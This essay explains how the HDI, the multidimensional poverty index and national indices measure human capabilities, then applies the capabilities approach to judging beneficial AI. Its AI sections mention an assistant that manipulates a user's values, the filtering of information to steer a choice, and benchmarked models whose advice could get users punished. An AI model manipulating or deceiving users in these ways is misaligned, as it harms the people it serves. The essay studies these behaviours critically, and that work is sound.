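The Human Development Index (HDI) originally combined life expectancy, literacy and purchasing power. A longer list would have been harder to explain, and many countries had no reliable figures for much else. The Human Development Report 1990 also named political freedom, human rights and self-respect among the things people value, so the three items were not meant to cover everything in a good life. Sen recommends choosing a list to suit its purpose, and this one was chosen to make ministers and journalists look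 beyond income.

The index still has three dimensions, though it now uses years of schooling instead of literacy. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a lower and an upper limit for each figure and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

The table applies these limits to India's figures for 2025, as given in Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026).

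| Dimension | India in 2025 | Limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72.5 years | 20 and 85 years | 0.808 |
| Education | 13 years of schooling expected for a child starting school | 0 and 18 years | 0.722 |
| Education | 7.3 years of schooling for the average adult | 0 and 15 years | 0.487 |
| Standard of living | National income of $10,332 per person | $100 and $75,000 | 0.701 |

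The two education scores average 0.604. For income, the formula uses the logarithm of each amount, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. UNDP does this because it treats income as a proxy for capabilities, and an extra dollar probably adds more to what people can do when they have little money. Income above $75,000 does not raise the score.

The index is the geometric mean of the three dimensions, which is the cube root of their product:

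HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP published 0.700, and rounding in the figures above can explain the difference. This value ranked India 127th of 193 countries and moved it for the first time into the "high human development" group, which starts at 0.700. The global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

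The geometric mean penalises uneven development. A country scoring 0.9 on health, 0.9 on income and 0.3 on education would have an ordinary average of 0.70 but an HDI of 0.62. However, a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another. If India's income per person doubled while the schooling a child could expect fell from 13 years to about 10, its HDI would stay the same. Under Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs, the extra income could not make up for the lost schooling.

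National averages also don't show who is doing badly. UNDP publishes a second version of the index that lowers each dimension's score according to how unequally it is distributed. Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, reports that this adjustment lowers India's score by 30 percent, to 0.490. Bhagatkar, an Indian politician, calls women "the biggest unfinished part" of the country's progress. Women's estimated income is $5,290 per person, compared with $15,069 for men.

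UNDP acknowledges that the adjustment cannot show whether the people who die young are also the ones who never went to school, because its figures on health, schooling and income come from different sources. To find that out, researchers need all the information about each household from one survey.

### Counting deprivations household by household

Sabina Alkire, who studied the Oxfam projects in Pakistan, and the American economist James Foster designed a method for using such surveys. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), which Alkire directs, have applied it since 2010 in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). It works in five steps:

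1. Choose indicators, and decide for each what counts as being deprived.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of a household's deprivations. Everyone in the household gets this score.
4. Count as poor everyone whose score is at least one third.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor (the headcount) by their average score (the intensity).

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) uses ten indicators. Two health indicators and two education indicators have a weight of 1/6 each. A household is deprived in health if a member is undernourished or if a child has died in the past five years, and in education if nobody has completed six years of school or if a child who should be in one of the first eight classes is not attending. The other six indicators concern the standard of living (cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water,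 electricity, housing and assets) and have a weight of 1/18 each.

Suppose a village has four households with 20 people between them.

| Household | People | Deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Undernourished child; nobody with six years of school; cooks with wood; shares a toilet | 8/18 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Nobody with six years of school; cooks with wood; no electricity | 5/18 | No |
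| C | 4 | Undernourished child; child out of school; all six living-standard items | 12/18 | Yes |
| D | 6 | Cooks with wood | 1/18 | No |

Households A and C are poor, so the headcount is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The intensity is the average score of those ten people, (6 × 8/18 + 4 × 12/18) ÷ 10, or 0.533. The village's MPI is 0.5 × 0.533, or 0.267.

Multiplying by intensity gives a government some credit for helping the poorest people. If it supplied household C with electricity and clean water, C would still be poor and the headcount would not change, but C's score would drop to 10/18 and the village's MPI to 0.244. An official who had to report only the headcount would do better to ignore C and make sure the child in household A had enough to eat, which would bring A's score down to 5/18, below the poverty cutoff.

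In the 108 countries that the 2026 update covers, 1.2 billion of 6.3 billion people (18.9 percent) are poor by this measure. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure is 51.4 percent. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports an increase of 51.5 million people since the previous update. Thirteen countries had new surveys, so part of the increase may reflect better information about earlier years. But of the 89 countries with figures for more than one year, 33 have halved their MPI in less than 15 years.

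The index comes closer than the HDI to Nussbaum's idea of a threshold, since it sets a minimum for each indicator and is assessed household by household. But the one-third rule departs from her view. A household whose only deprivation is an undernourished child scores 1/6, so nobody in it counts as poor and the national figure leaves out the child's hunger. On Nussbaum's view, that child still has a complaint of injustice, however good the family's housing and sanitation are.

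The rule does have an advantage for people who choose to live without certain things. An Amish family that cooks with wood and has no electricity scores only 2/18. Its children leave school after the eighth grade, but the index requires no more schooling than that. If a single deprivation made a household poor, most of these families would count as poor, and the Amish would have good reason to object.

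Treating the household as a unit is harder to defend. Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala, educated only her sons. If one of them had finished six years of school and still lived at home, the index would have counted everyone there as having enough schooling, including Jayamma and her daughters. The index can also miss a girl who eats less than her brothers if the survey did not weigh or measure her. Researchers can analyse the same surveys person by person, but the published total isn't calculated that way.

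### How countries change the list

A government can build its own index by keeping the Alkire-Foster method and changing the indicators, weights and cutoffs. OPHI runs a network of 61 countries and 19 organisations that share their experience of this, although not every member has an official national index. The table compares the global index with three national measures. Bhutan's applies the method to happiness instead of poverty, and Mexico's combines a similar count of deprivations with income.

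| Measure | Dimensions | Weights | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global MPI | Health; education; standard of living | One third each | Poor if deprived in a third of the weighted indicators |
| Mexico | Income; six social rights, including health care, social security and food | Income and rights judged separately | Poor if income is too low and at least one right is unmet |
| Colombia | Household education; conditions of children and young people; work; health; housing and public services | One fifth each | Poor if deprived in a third of the weighted indicators |
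| Bhutan's Gross National Happiness | Nine domains, including culture, community, time use, governance and nature | One ninth each | Happy if sufficient in about two thirds of the weighted indicators |

Some of the differences reflect what is normal in each country. Colombia counts long-term unemployment and informal jobs, which few surveys in the poorest countries record well. Mexico introduced its measure in 2009 under a law on social development, and took the six rights from its own legislation. A Mexican with a low income counts as poor if even one of these rights is unmet, so an excellent house does not make up for having no health care. This rule is closer to Nussbaum's refusal of trade-offs than the global index is. But a person without health care whose income is just above the income line counts as "vulnerable" instead of poor.

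Bhutan's index covers much more of Nussbaum's list. It measures how much time people have for leisure and sleep, how much they trust their neighbours, whether they feel responsible for the environment, and whether they think they have freedom of speech and can vote. The king who made Gross National Happiness famous in the 1970s ruled a Buddhist country that had very little contact with Western philosophy, so the index is some evidence that people other than Western academics care about nature and play. The Bhutanese researchers who built the index worked with Alkire, so it is not independent evidence about the method or the exact questions.

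The index also includes practices that Nussbaum would leave to individuals. It covers how often people pray and meditate, and whether they consider karma in daily life. Another indicator covers *driglam namzha*, the traditional code of dress and etiquette. In 1989 the government required all citizens to follow this code in public, including the Nepali-speaking minority in the south, many of whom were Hindus with their own customs. Within a few years tens of thousands of people from this minority were living in refugee camps in Nepal. A citizen who doesn't care for the code can still count as happy, since the cutoff allows her to fall short in a third of the index. But she has less room to fall short elsewhere than a neighbour who follows the majority's customs. Nussbaum lets nations specify her list in their own ways, but she also insists on equal standing for minorities, and this indicator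 judges everyone partly by the majority's way of life.

Health, education and material living standards appear in some form in all four measures. However, the designers did not choose these items independently, since most national indices start from the global one or from OPHI's advice, much as the researchers in Florence sorted the children's answers into categories they had already prepared. The longer national lists are more informative, because a government that adds social security or community life has made a choice that did not come from the global index.

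### The freedom index of 1991

None of UNDP's main indices measures political liberty, though UNDP once tried to. Its *Human Development Report 1991* introduced a "human freedom index", which ranked 88 countries on 40 indicators, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress*. The ratings came from a guide by the British writer Charles Humana. They covered censorship, torture, fair trials, travel, freedom of religion, and whether the law allowed sex between consenting adults of the same sex. North Korea, Cuba and Vietnam each scored 5 out of 40, and South Korea scored 14, about the same as Mexico and Thailand (Cowin, 1992, *U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development*).

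Haq pointed out that countries with good primary schools, clean water and enough food also tended to be free. Wealth or peace could lead to both, so this does not show that freedom causes development. But Haq did not need a causal claim to include freedom, because he and Sen both thought freedom was part of what development is for.

Many governments of developing countries protested at the United Nations that the index measured them by Western standards and that UNDP had no business grading its members' politics. Some also feared that donors would use the scores to decide who got aid. The index also drew technical complaints because its ratings depended heavily on one man's judgement and described the world of 1985, before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell.

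The fear about aid was reasonable. Cowin, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that UNDP planned to spend almost $22 million in North Korea over five years and only $1.8 million in South Korea. He wanted the United States to withhold its contribution until UNDP treated political freedom and free markets as conditions of development. He thought the index was too weak because it did not cover economic freedom properly. A poor country with a low score could expect critics in Washington to use the score to argue against its aid, and its citizens would then lose clinics and schools because their rulers censored the press.

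UNDP gave in the following year, and its 1992 report replaced the ranking with a "political freedom index", publishing only averages for groups of countries. Cowin gives these as 83.7 for the high-income group, which included the United States, Britain and Japan, 60.8 for the middle-income group and 42.8 for the low-income group. Readers could not tell from these averages how any one government had done. In the same report, UNDP's *Political freedom and human development* (1992) said that if people are not free to make choices, the whole process of development "becomes a mockery". Later reports discussed democracy and human rights at length but did not bring the index back.

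This episode is good evidence that governments accept comparison on some of Nussbaum's items more readily than on others. They had complained little about a ranking by life expectancy and literacy, though it embarrassed some of them too. The episode is much weaker evidence about what their citizens accept. Many of the governments that objected scored low because they prevented people from speaking freely, and Sen gives no weight to silence that a government has imposed. Not every government that objected rejected the freedoms themselves, since a state can accept that censorship is wrong and still deny that a UN agency should rate its record.

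### What governments accept when they use these measures

UNDP calculates HDI scores whether or not governments want them, so a country's place in the ranking does not show that its government agrees with the index. There is stronger evidence of agreement when a government quotes its score with approval. After India reached 0.700, its health minister, J. P. Nadda, welcomed the report and said that the country's progress towards the prime minister's vision of a developed India was finding "reflection in global reports", according to Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026). But a government can welcome a good score out of national pride. Publishing a score that had fallen and changing policy in response would show more commitment.

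Governments can also value everything in the index for reasons that have nothing to do with what people are owed. A ruling party may want healthy, educated citizens because they make better workers and soldiers. China's HDI of 0.813 puts it in the "very high" group, yet its citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of power. Its leaders can be proud of this score without conceding anything about free speech. They might also see no reason to educate a child whose disability will keep her from ever working, whereas Nussbaum says this child has the same entitlement as any other.

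The measures cover only a small part of what Nussbaum means by capabilities. The HDI combines life expectancy and years of schooling, which are functionings, with income, which is a resource. It ignores conversion factors, so a wheelchair user's income counts the same as anyone else's. Neither the HDI nor the global MPI directly measures bodily integrity, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, play or political control, all of which are on Nussbaum's list.

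At this level of poverty, going without something is good evidence that a person lacks the capability, because nearly everyone who could have it would take it. The MPI would wrongly count Gandhi as deprived while he was fasting, but very few undernourished people are fasting for a cause, and no parent chooses to have a child die. For children, Nussbaum wants governments to secure the functioning itself. The difference between functioning and capability matters more for voting, worship and leisure, which many people freely decline, so a longer index would have to measure opportunities. Bhutan's index does this in part by including a question about whether people feel free to speak, though someone afraid of the government may not answer truthfully.

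UNDP's 2026 Human Development Report introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, which touches on the eighth capability, living with concern for other species. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on this index and those with very high human development average 0.61, so richer countries lose the lead they have on the HDI. But UNDP keeps the index separate from the HDI, so governments that score badly on nature can still cite their HDI score alone.

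Defenders of a universal list can answer that agreement on a minimum is still agreement. The best evidence for this is the Sustainable Development Goals rather than any index. All 193 members of the United Nations adopted the goals in 2015, including a target to at least halve the proportion of people living in poverty "in all its dimensions" by 2030. The governments included monarchies, communist states and democracies, with citizens of every major religion, and none of them had to accept Nussbaum's theory or any other. An overlapping consensus would also let each support the goal for its own reasons. However, the target refers to poverty "according to national definitions", so the governments agreed that poverty has several dimensions but left each country to decide which. For Rawls, they would also have to keep to the goal if it stopped being useful to them, and adopting it doesn't show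 that they would.

Agreement on a minimum can still have consequences that a government dislikes. The MPI counts a household as deprived in school attendance if a child who should be in one of the first eight classes is not in school, and it makes no exception for girls. The Taliban bar Afghan girls from school after the sixth class, so every Afghan household with a girl who should be in the seventh or eighth class is deprived on this indicator, however rich or devout it is. The Taliban could accept the rest of the index, but to accept this indicator they would have to admit that their own law makes people poorer.

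## Can a capability list be the target for beneficial AI?

Governments use capability measures to judge what their policies do for people, and some philosophers and computer scientists want to judge artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Almost everyone agrees that AI should benefit people, but this gives developers little guidance until someone defines benefit. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) noted that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI did not mention benefit, and that others described it so broadly that a developer's profits could count.

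Income is the easiest benefit of AI to measure, but average income can rise while the people whose work AI replaced lose their livelihoods. The same income also gives different people different opportunities. For example, a wheelchair user may be able to do less with it than a neighbour who can walk.

A developer who instead asks whether users like what they get runs into the problem of adaptive preferences. Vasanti, the SEWA member who saw little point in schooling, might have been satisfied with an assistant that read everything aloud to her and never offered to teach her to read. People also have passing wishes that they later regret. London and Heidari describe someone who, while sober, installs software to stop himself from sending messages when he is drunk. If being helpful meant doing what he wanted at that moment, the software would count as unhelpful whenever it blocked a message,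 even though he installed it to do that.

### A formal model of benefit

Philosophers have applied the capabilities approach to care robots and medical technology since about 2010. Two papers, from 2021 and 2023, turned it into a general standard for beneficial AI. London and Heidari's is the later and more precise of the two. They adapted Sen's notation, so that for each person the model includes:

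- *x*, the resources she can get, including information and any AI system she can buy
- *c*, her own characteristics, such as her eyesight and whether she can read
- *s*, the conditions of her society, such as its roads and customs
- *f*, the way she chooses to use her resources
- *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), the combination of functionings that results

Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the combinations she could choose. The model rates each one on Nussbaum's ten capabilities and sets a minimum for each capability. The combinations that reach every minimum make up *Q\**, which London and Heidari call her real freedom. The model also rates each combination on her own considered goals, without adding the ratings into a single score. A combination is among the best lives open to her, *M*, if no alternative is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

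An AI system may affect her only if it meets two conditions:

1. If *Q\** contained at least one option before, it must still contain one afterwards.
2. For every life in *M*, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own goals.

A system can meet both conditions without doing her much good. London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful if it improves her real freedom, or if it improves the best lives open to her without leaving her worse off as judged by her own goals. For many people, a speaker that plays music on command does neither.

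One of their examples is an older adult whose memory is starting to fail, so she struggles to plan meals and buys the same groceries twice. The table adds invented ratings out of 10, with a minimum of 5 for each capability. It includes only two capabilities and two goals for simplicity.

| Option | Capability: bodily health | Capability: control over her environment | Goal: privacy | Goal: entertaining friends |
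|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone without help | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Move in with her son | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Live alone with an AI meal planner | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Live alone with the planner and a monitor that reports to her son | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

At first she has only the top two options. She would rather live alone, but her health would then fall below the minimum, so her real freedom is limited to moving in with her son. The meal planner is a meaningful benefit in both senses. It lets her live at home in adequate health, and it makes entertaining easier without reducing her privacy.

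Suppose her son installs the monitor and she can't switch it off. She still has options that reach both minimums, so the first condition holds. But none of them gives her the privacy she had, so the second condition fails and the monitor is impermissible. Someone who looked only at her health would have called the monitor an improvement. London and Heidari call imposing it on her unjustified paternalism. They would allow her son to override her only to bring about what she would choose if she knew some fact that nobody could tell her in time. For example, a friend could pull her off the wrong train if there were no time to explain.

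Under London and Heidari's formula, a new option improves a person's real freedom only if it is better than some option already in *Q\**. If she is so badly off that *Q\** is empty, nothing can meet this condition, yet London and Heidari say that lifting people above a minimum is the most significant benefit. They could repair the formula by counting any change from an empty *Q\** to a non-empty one as an improvement. The gap does little practical harm, because they offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers and do not intend anyone to automate it.

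### Should communities choose the capabilities?

The earlier paper, *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), leaves the choice of capabilities to the people a project will affect. It criticizes researchers working on "AI for social good" for rarely saying what they mean by good. It proposes that researchers treat affected people as partners, compensate them for their time, and let them end the project. Together they would work out what people want to be able to do, and which of these abilities matter most to the most vulnerable.

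Bondi and colleagues do not want to settle this by a simple vote, because a majority might choose to build a polluting factory beside a river at the expense of the people who live there. They prefer moderated discussion aimed at an overlapping consensus, and they insist that nobody should lose basic entitlements for the sake of the general welfare. That principle is a good reason to reject the factory, but the community did not choose it. If the residents talked it over and still wanted to sacrifice the people by the river, Bondi and colleagues would have to overrule them, so their approach has some fixed content too.

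Finding people who can speak for a community is also hard. Bondi and colleagues describe two workshops in Mumbai on using AI against tuberculosis. They report that the workshops brought together researchers, health officials, non-profits and experts from industry and other fields, but they do not mention patients.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, start from Nussbaum's list instead. On their reading, a society may add to the ten capabilities but cannot remove any without violating human dignity, and an AI tool is ethically questionable if it damages one of them. To judge this, they look at which conversion factors the developers assume users have. One widely used American program estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost, which works only for people who can get care. The program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white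 patients.

Ratti and Graves also imagine a program that selects people with diabetes for home-delivered meals. If its developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the program will fail people who are homeless. Ratti and Graves would have ethicists or social scientists within the company look for such assumptions. Their search would be useful whether or not anyone accepts Nussbaum's list, because people need somewhere to keep frozen meals. The list matters more when a tool helps people in one way and harms them in another. But Ratti and Graves illustrate their audit with health alone, and the older woman's monitor would pass an audit that checked nothing else. They also find Nussbaum's threshold unclear and do not propose one of their own.

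### AI and choice in the 2025 Human Development Report

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) examines how AI can strengthen or undermine people's agency. In its summary, UNDP argues that people's choices are what really matter and that headlines about AI's feats obscure this. A passage in Islamic Economics Project's *Articles on Islamic Economics* (2025) calls choice "the currency of agency".

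UNDP also commissioned a survey that reached more than 21,000 people in 21 countries and 36 languages, according to its *AI and Human Development* (2025). About 20 percent already used AI. In countries with low, medium or high human development, about two thirds expected to use it in education, health and work. Global Issues' *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development* (2025) reports that around 60 percent of all respondents expected AI to have a good effect on their work, and that 70 percent of those in countries with low or medium human development expected it to make them more productive.

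These figures show that people in poor countries were hopeful about AI, but higher productivity is only a means to a better life. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, so the share who use AI is out of date. In 19 of the 21 countries the interviews were by telephone, and telephone surveys tend to miss women whose relatives control the phone. UNDP's *A matter of choice*, a set of slides, adds that most AI systems represent the values of developed countries. If so, the options AI offers people elsewhere may not suit their lives.

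### Two evaluations from 2026

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Sen's conversion factors. The researchers gave 400 requests for advice to 15 language models. Each request came from an imaginary person whose circumstances ruled out an obvious solution, though the person never said so. In one, a doctoral student in the United States could not attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. The researchers took the circumstances from reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. One of the 15 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored all the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores of four models.

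| Model | Understood the situation | Gave advice the person could act on | Avoided physical harm | Avoided punishment by family, employer or community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 |

All 15 models were better at understanding people's situations than at advising on them, by 24 percent on average. GPT-6.1 Sol had almost closed this gap, but its advice was almost as likely as GPT-5.5's to get someone punished by their family or community. For example, when a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models told him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

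People from the regions concerned checked 200 of the requests and recognised the intended situation in 189. All the requests were in English, and each model saw only one message, whereas in a real conversation the person could explain more. A more basic limitation is that the scores reward advice that fits a person's constraints, even if it does nothing to loosen them. An Afghan girl whom the Taliban have barred from school could safely follow advice to give up on education. Iranmanesh and colleagues do not use a list of capabilities, so their scores do not reflect the idea that she is owed an education.

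In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did use Nussbaum's list, leaving out play and other species. They gave each of 12 people a question about sexual and reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression. Each person looked for the answer with Google Search, ChatGPT and a health chatbot that gave fixed replies. The same feature could help one person and hinder another. Google's list of sources let a non-binary participant choose organisations that openly supported people like them, while others found it too much to read. ChatGPT's answers were easier to act on, but their confident tone discouraged some people from checking them. One person trusted its answer "because it's given to me so confidently", while admitting that this was unwise.

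Twelve people used each tool for at most ten minutes, so their results cannot show how common these effects are. The results do show why an average satisfaction score is a poor measure of capabilities, since it would have hidden the people who were left worse off.

### One assistant in two societies

Suppose a woman in Norway and a woman in rural Malawi ask the same assistant how to earn their own money. The Norwegian woman can register a business, open an account and sue a customer who refuses to pay. The Malawian woman's husband forbids her to trade, as some husbands in Mchinji did, and he sometimes reads her phone.

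If both get the same answer, only the Norwegian can safely use it. But the assistant could also fail the Malawian woman by adapting too much. If it guesses from her location that she needs her husband's permission, and mentions only the work he would allow, she may never hear about a women's savings group in the next village. The same guess would be wrong about many other Malawian women, whose husbands are happy for them to trade.

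The assistant should therefore ask about her circumstances and tell her about the options her husband rejects, along with the risks of each. London and Heidari's model supports this, because it treats information as a resource and filtering what someone knows to steer her choice as deception. If her husband reads her phone, even a list of options could put her in danger, so the assistant may first have to ask whether she can talk privately. It should not press her to defy him, and it should not report the conversation to anyone.

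The village elders may object that this will change the community, and they may be right. An assistant could suggest trading to every woman with a phone within a year, whereas a new law affects only the women who hear about it. This is a reason for the assistant to answer questions instead of campaigning for a way of life, but not a reason to withhold information from an adult who asks for it.

The threshold that applies to the two women is harder to determine. London and Heidari's minimum is the same in every society and varies only with a person's characteristics. It can be lower for someone with a profound disability, whereas Nussbaum gives such a person the same entitlements as everyone else. Nussbaum lets each nation set its own thresholds within limits. On either view, the company that makes the assistant is a poor choice to set the thresholds. Its assistant can teach bookkeeping in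 both countries, but the company has no authority to decide how much health care Malawi owes its citizens and will not build the clinics needed to provide it.

A company can still apply the list to its own conduct by making sure its product does not push anyone below a reasonable minimum. It could rely on national law and human rights treaties to determine what governments owe people, but these conflict over the Taliban's ban on secondary school for girls. A company must either go against the government by offering Afghan girls mathematics lessons or help enforce the ban by withholding them.

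### Use and reliance

A developer can easily count how often people use an assistant, but use is a functioning, something people do, while a capability is the opportunity to do it. A woman who never uses the assistant may not need it because she has a good teacher nearby, or she may be unable to use it because her husband keeps the phone. Heavy use may mean that people have new opportunities, or that the local clinic has closed. To measure opportunity, researchers have to ask people who don't use the assistant why not, and find out whether those who do can act on its advice. They could also give women in some villages private access a year before women in others, and compare what the two groups could do if they wanted to, such as see a nurse or keep their own earnings.

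Counting use also makes dependence look like success. London and Heidari point out that once people rely on a system for something essential, its faults become dangerous, and the company that controls it can demand more from them, such as personal data. After five years with the meal planner, the older woman might be less able to shop without it than when she started using it.

Relying on an assistant does not in itself weaken practical reason, which concerns how a person wants to live. People have long relied on doctors and lawyers without losing it, and someone who no longer fills in her own tax forms has more time to think about her life. Letting the assistant decide whether she should leave her husband is different. The participants in Zhong and colleagues' study who trusted ChatGPT too readily were careless about checking facts. That matters, but a ten-minute session with a chatbot cannot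 show whether people gradually stop thinking for themselves about larger questions.

London and Heidari's model could miss such a change, because it treats a person's goals as fixed. Suppose an assistant slowly persuades the older woman that privacy is unimportant. Her only remaining goal in the table is then to entertain friends, which she can do equally well with or without the monitor. The monitor now meets both conditions, but only because the assistant changed what she wants. An evaluator using Nussbaum's list could still object that the assistant had damaged her practical reason.

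### A fixed list or a local one?

A strong argument for a fixed list is that a company whose product influences what people want should not be able to define benefit as giving them what they want. A fixed list also protects people whom a community panel might ignore, and it lets researchers use the same headings to compare an assistant's effects in many countries.

On the other hand, the ten capabilities are too general to design anything with. Designers also need details that local people know, such as who owns a freezer and which women have husbands who read their phones. Local people may also value things that are not on the list. The women in Malawi valued good conduct highly, and might want an assistant that helps them keep the peace with their neighbours as well as earn money. If most AI systems already represent the values of developed countries, a foreign company that enforces an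 American philosopher's list may add to the imbalance.

A capability list can be combined with decisions by the people affected. The list would set a minimum that no AI system may push anyone below, and those people would decide what else the system is for. Ratti and Graves allow additions to the list, and Bondi and colleagues limit what a community may decide, so neither proposal would have to change much.

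The combination works well for the monitor and the factory, but less well where people reject part of the list. Suppose a panel of parents asks that their school's AI tutor never tell pupils that gay people deserve equal treatment. If the list is the minimum, the developer has to refuse, and the parents would have a say in everything about the tutor except the matter they cared about most.
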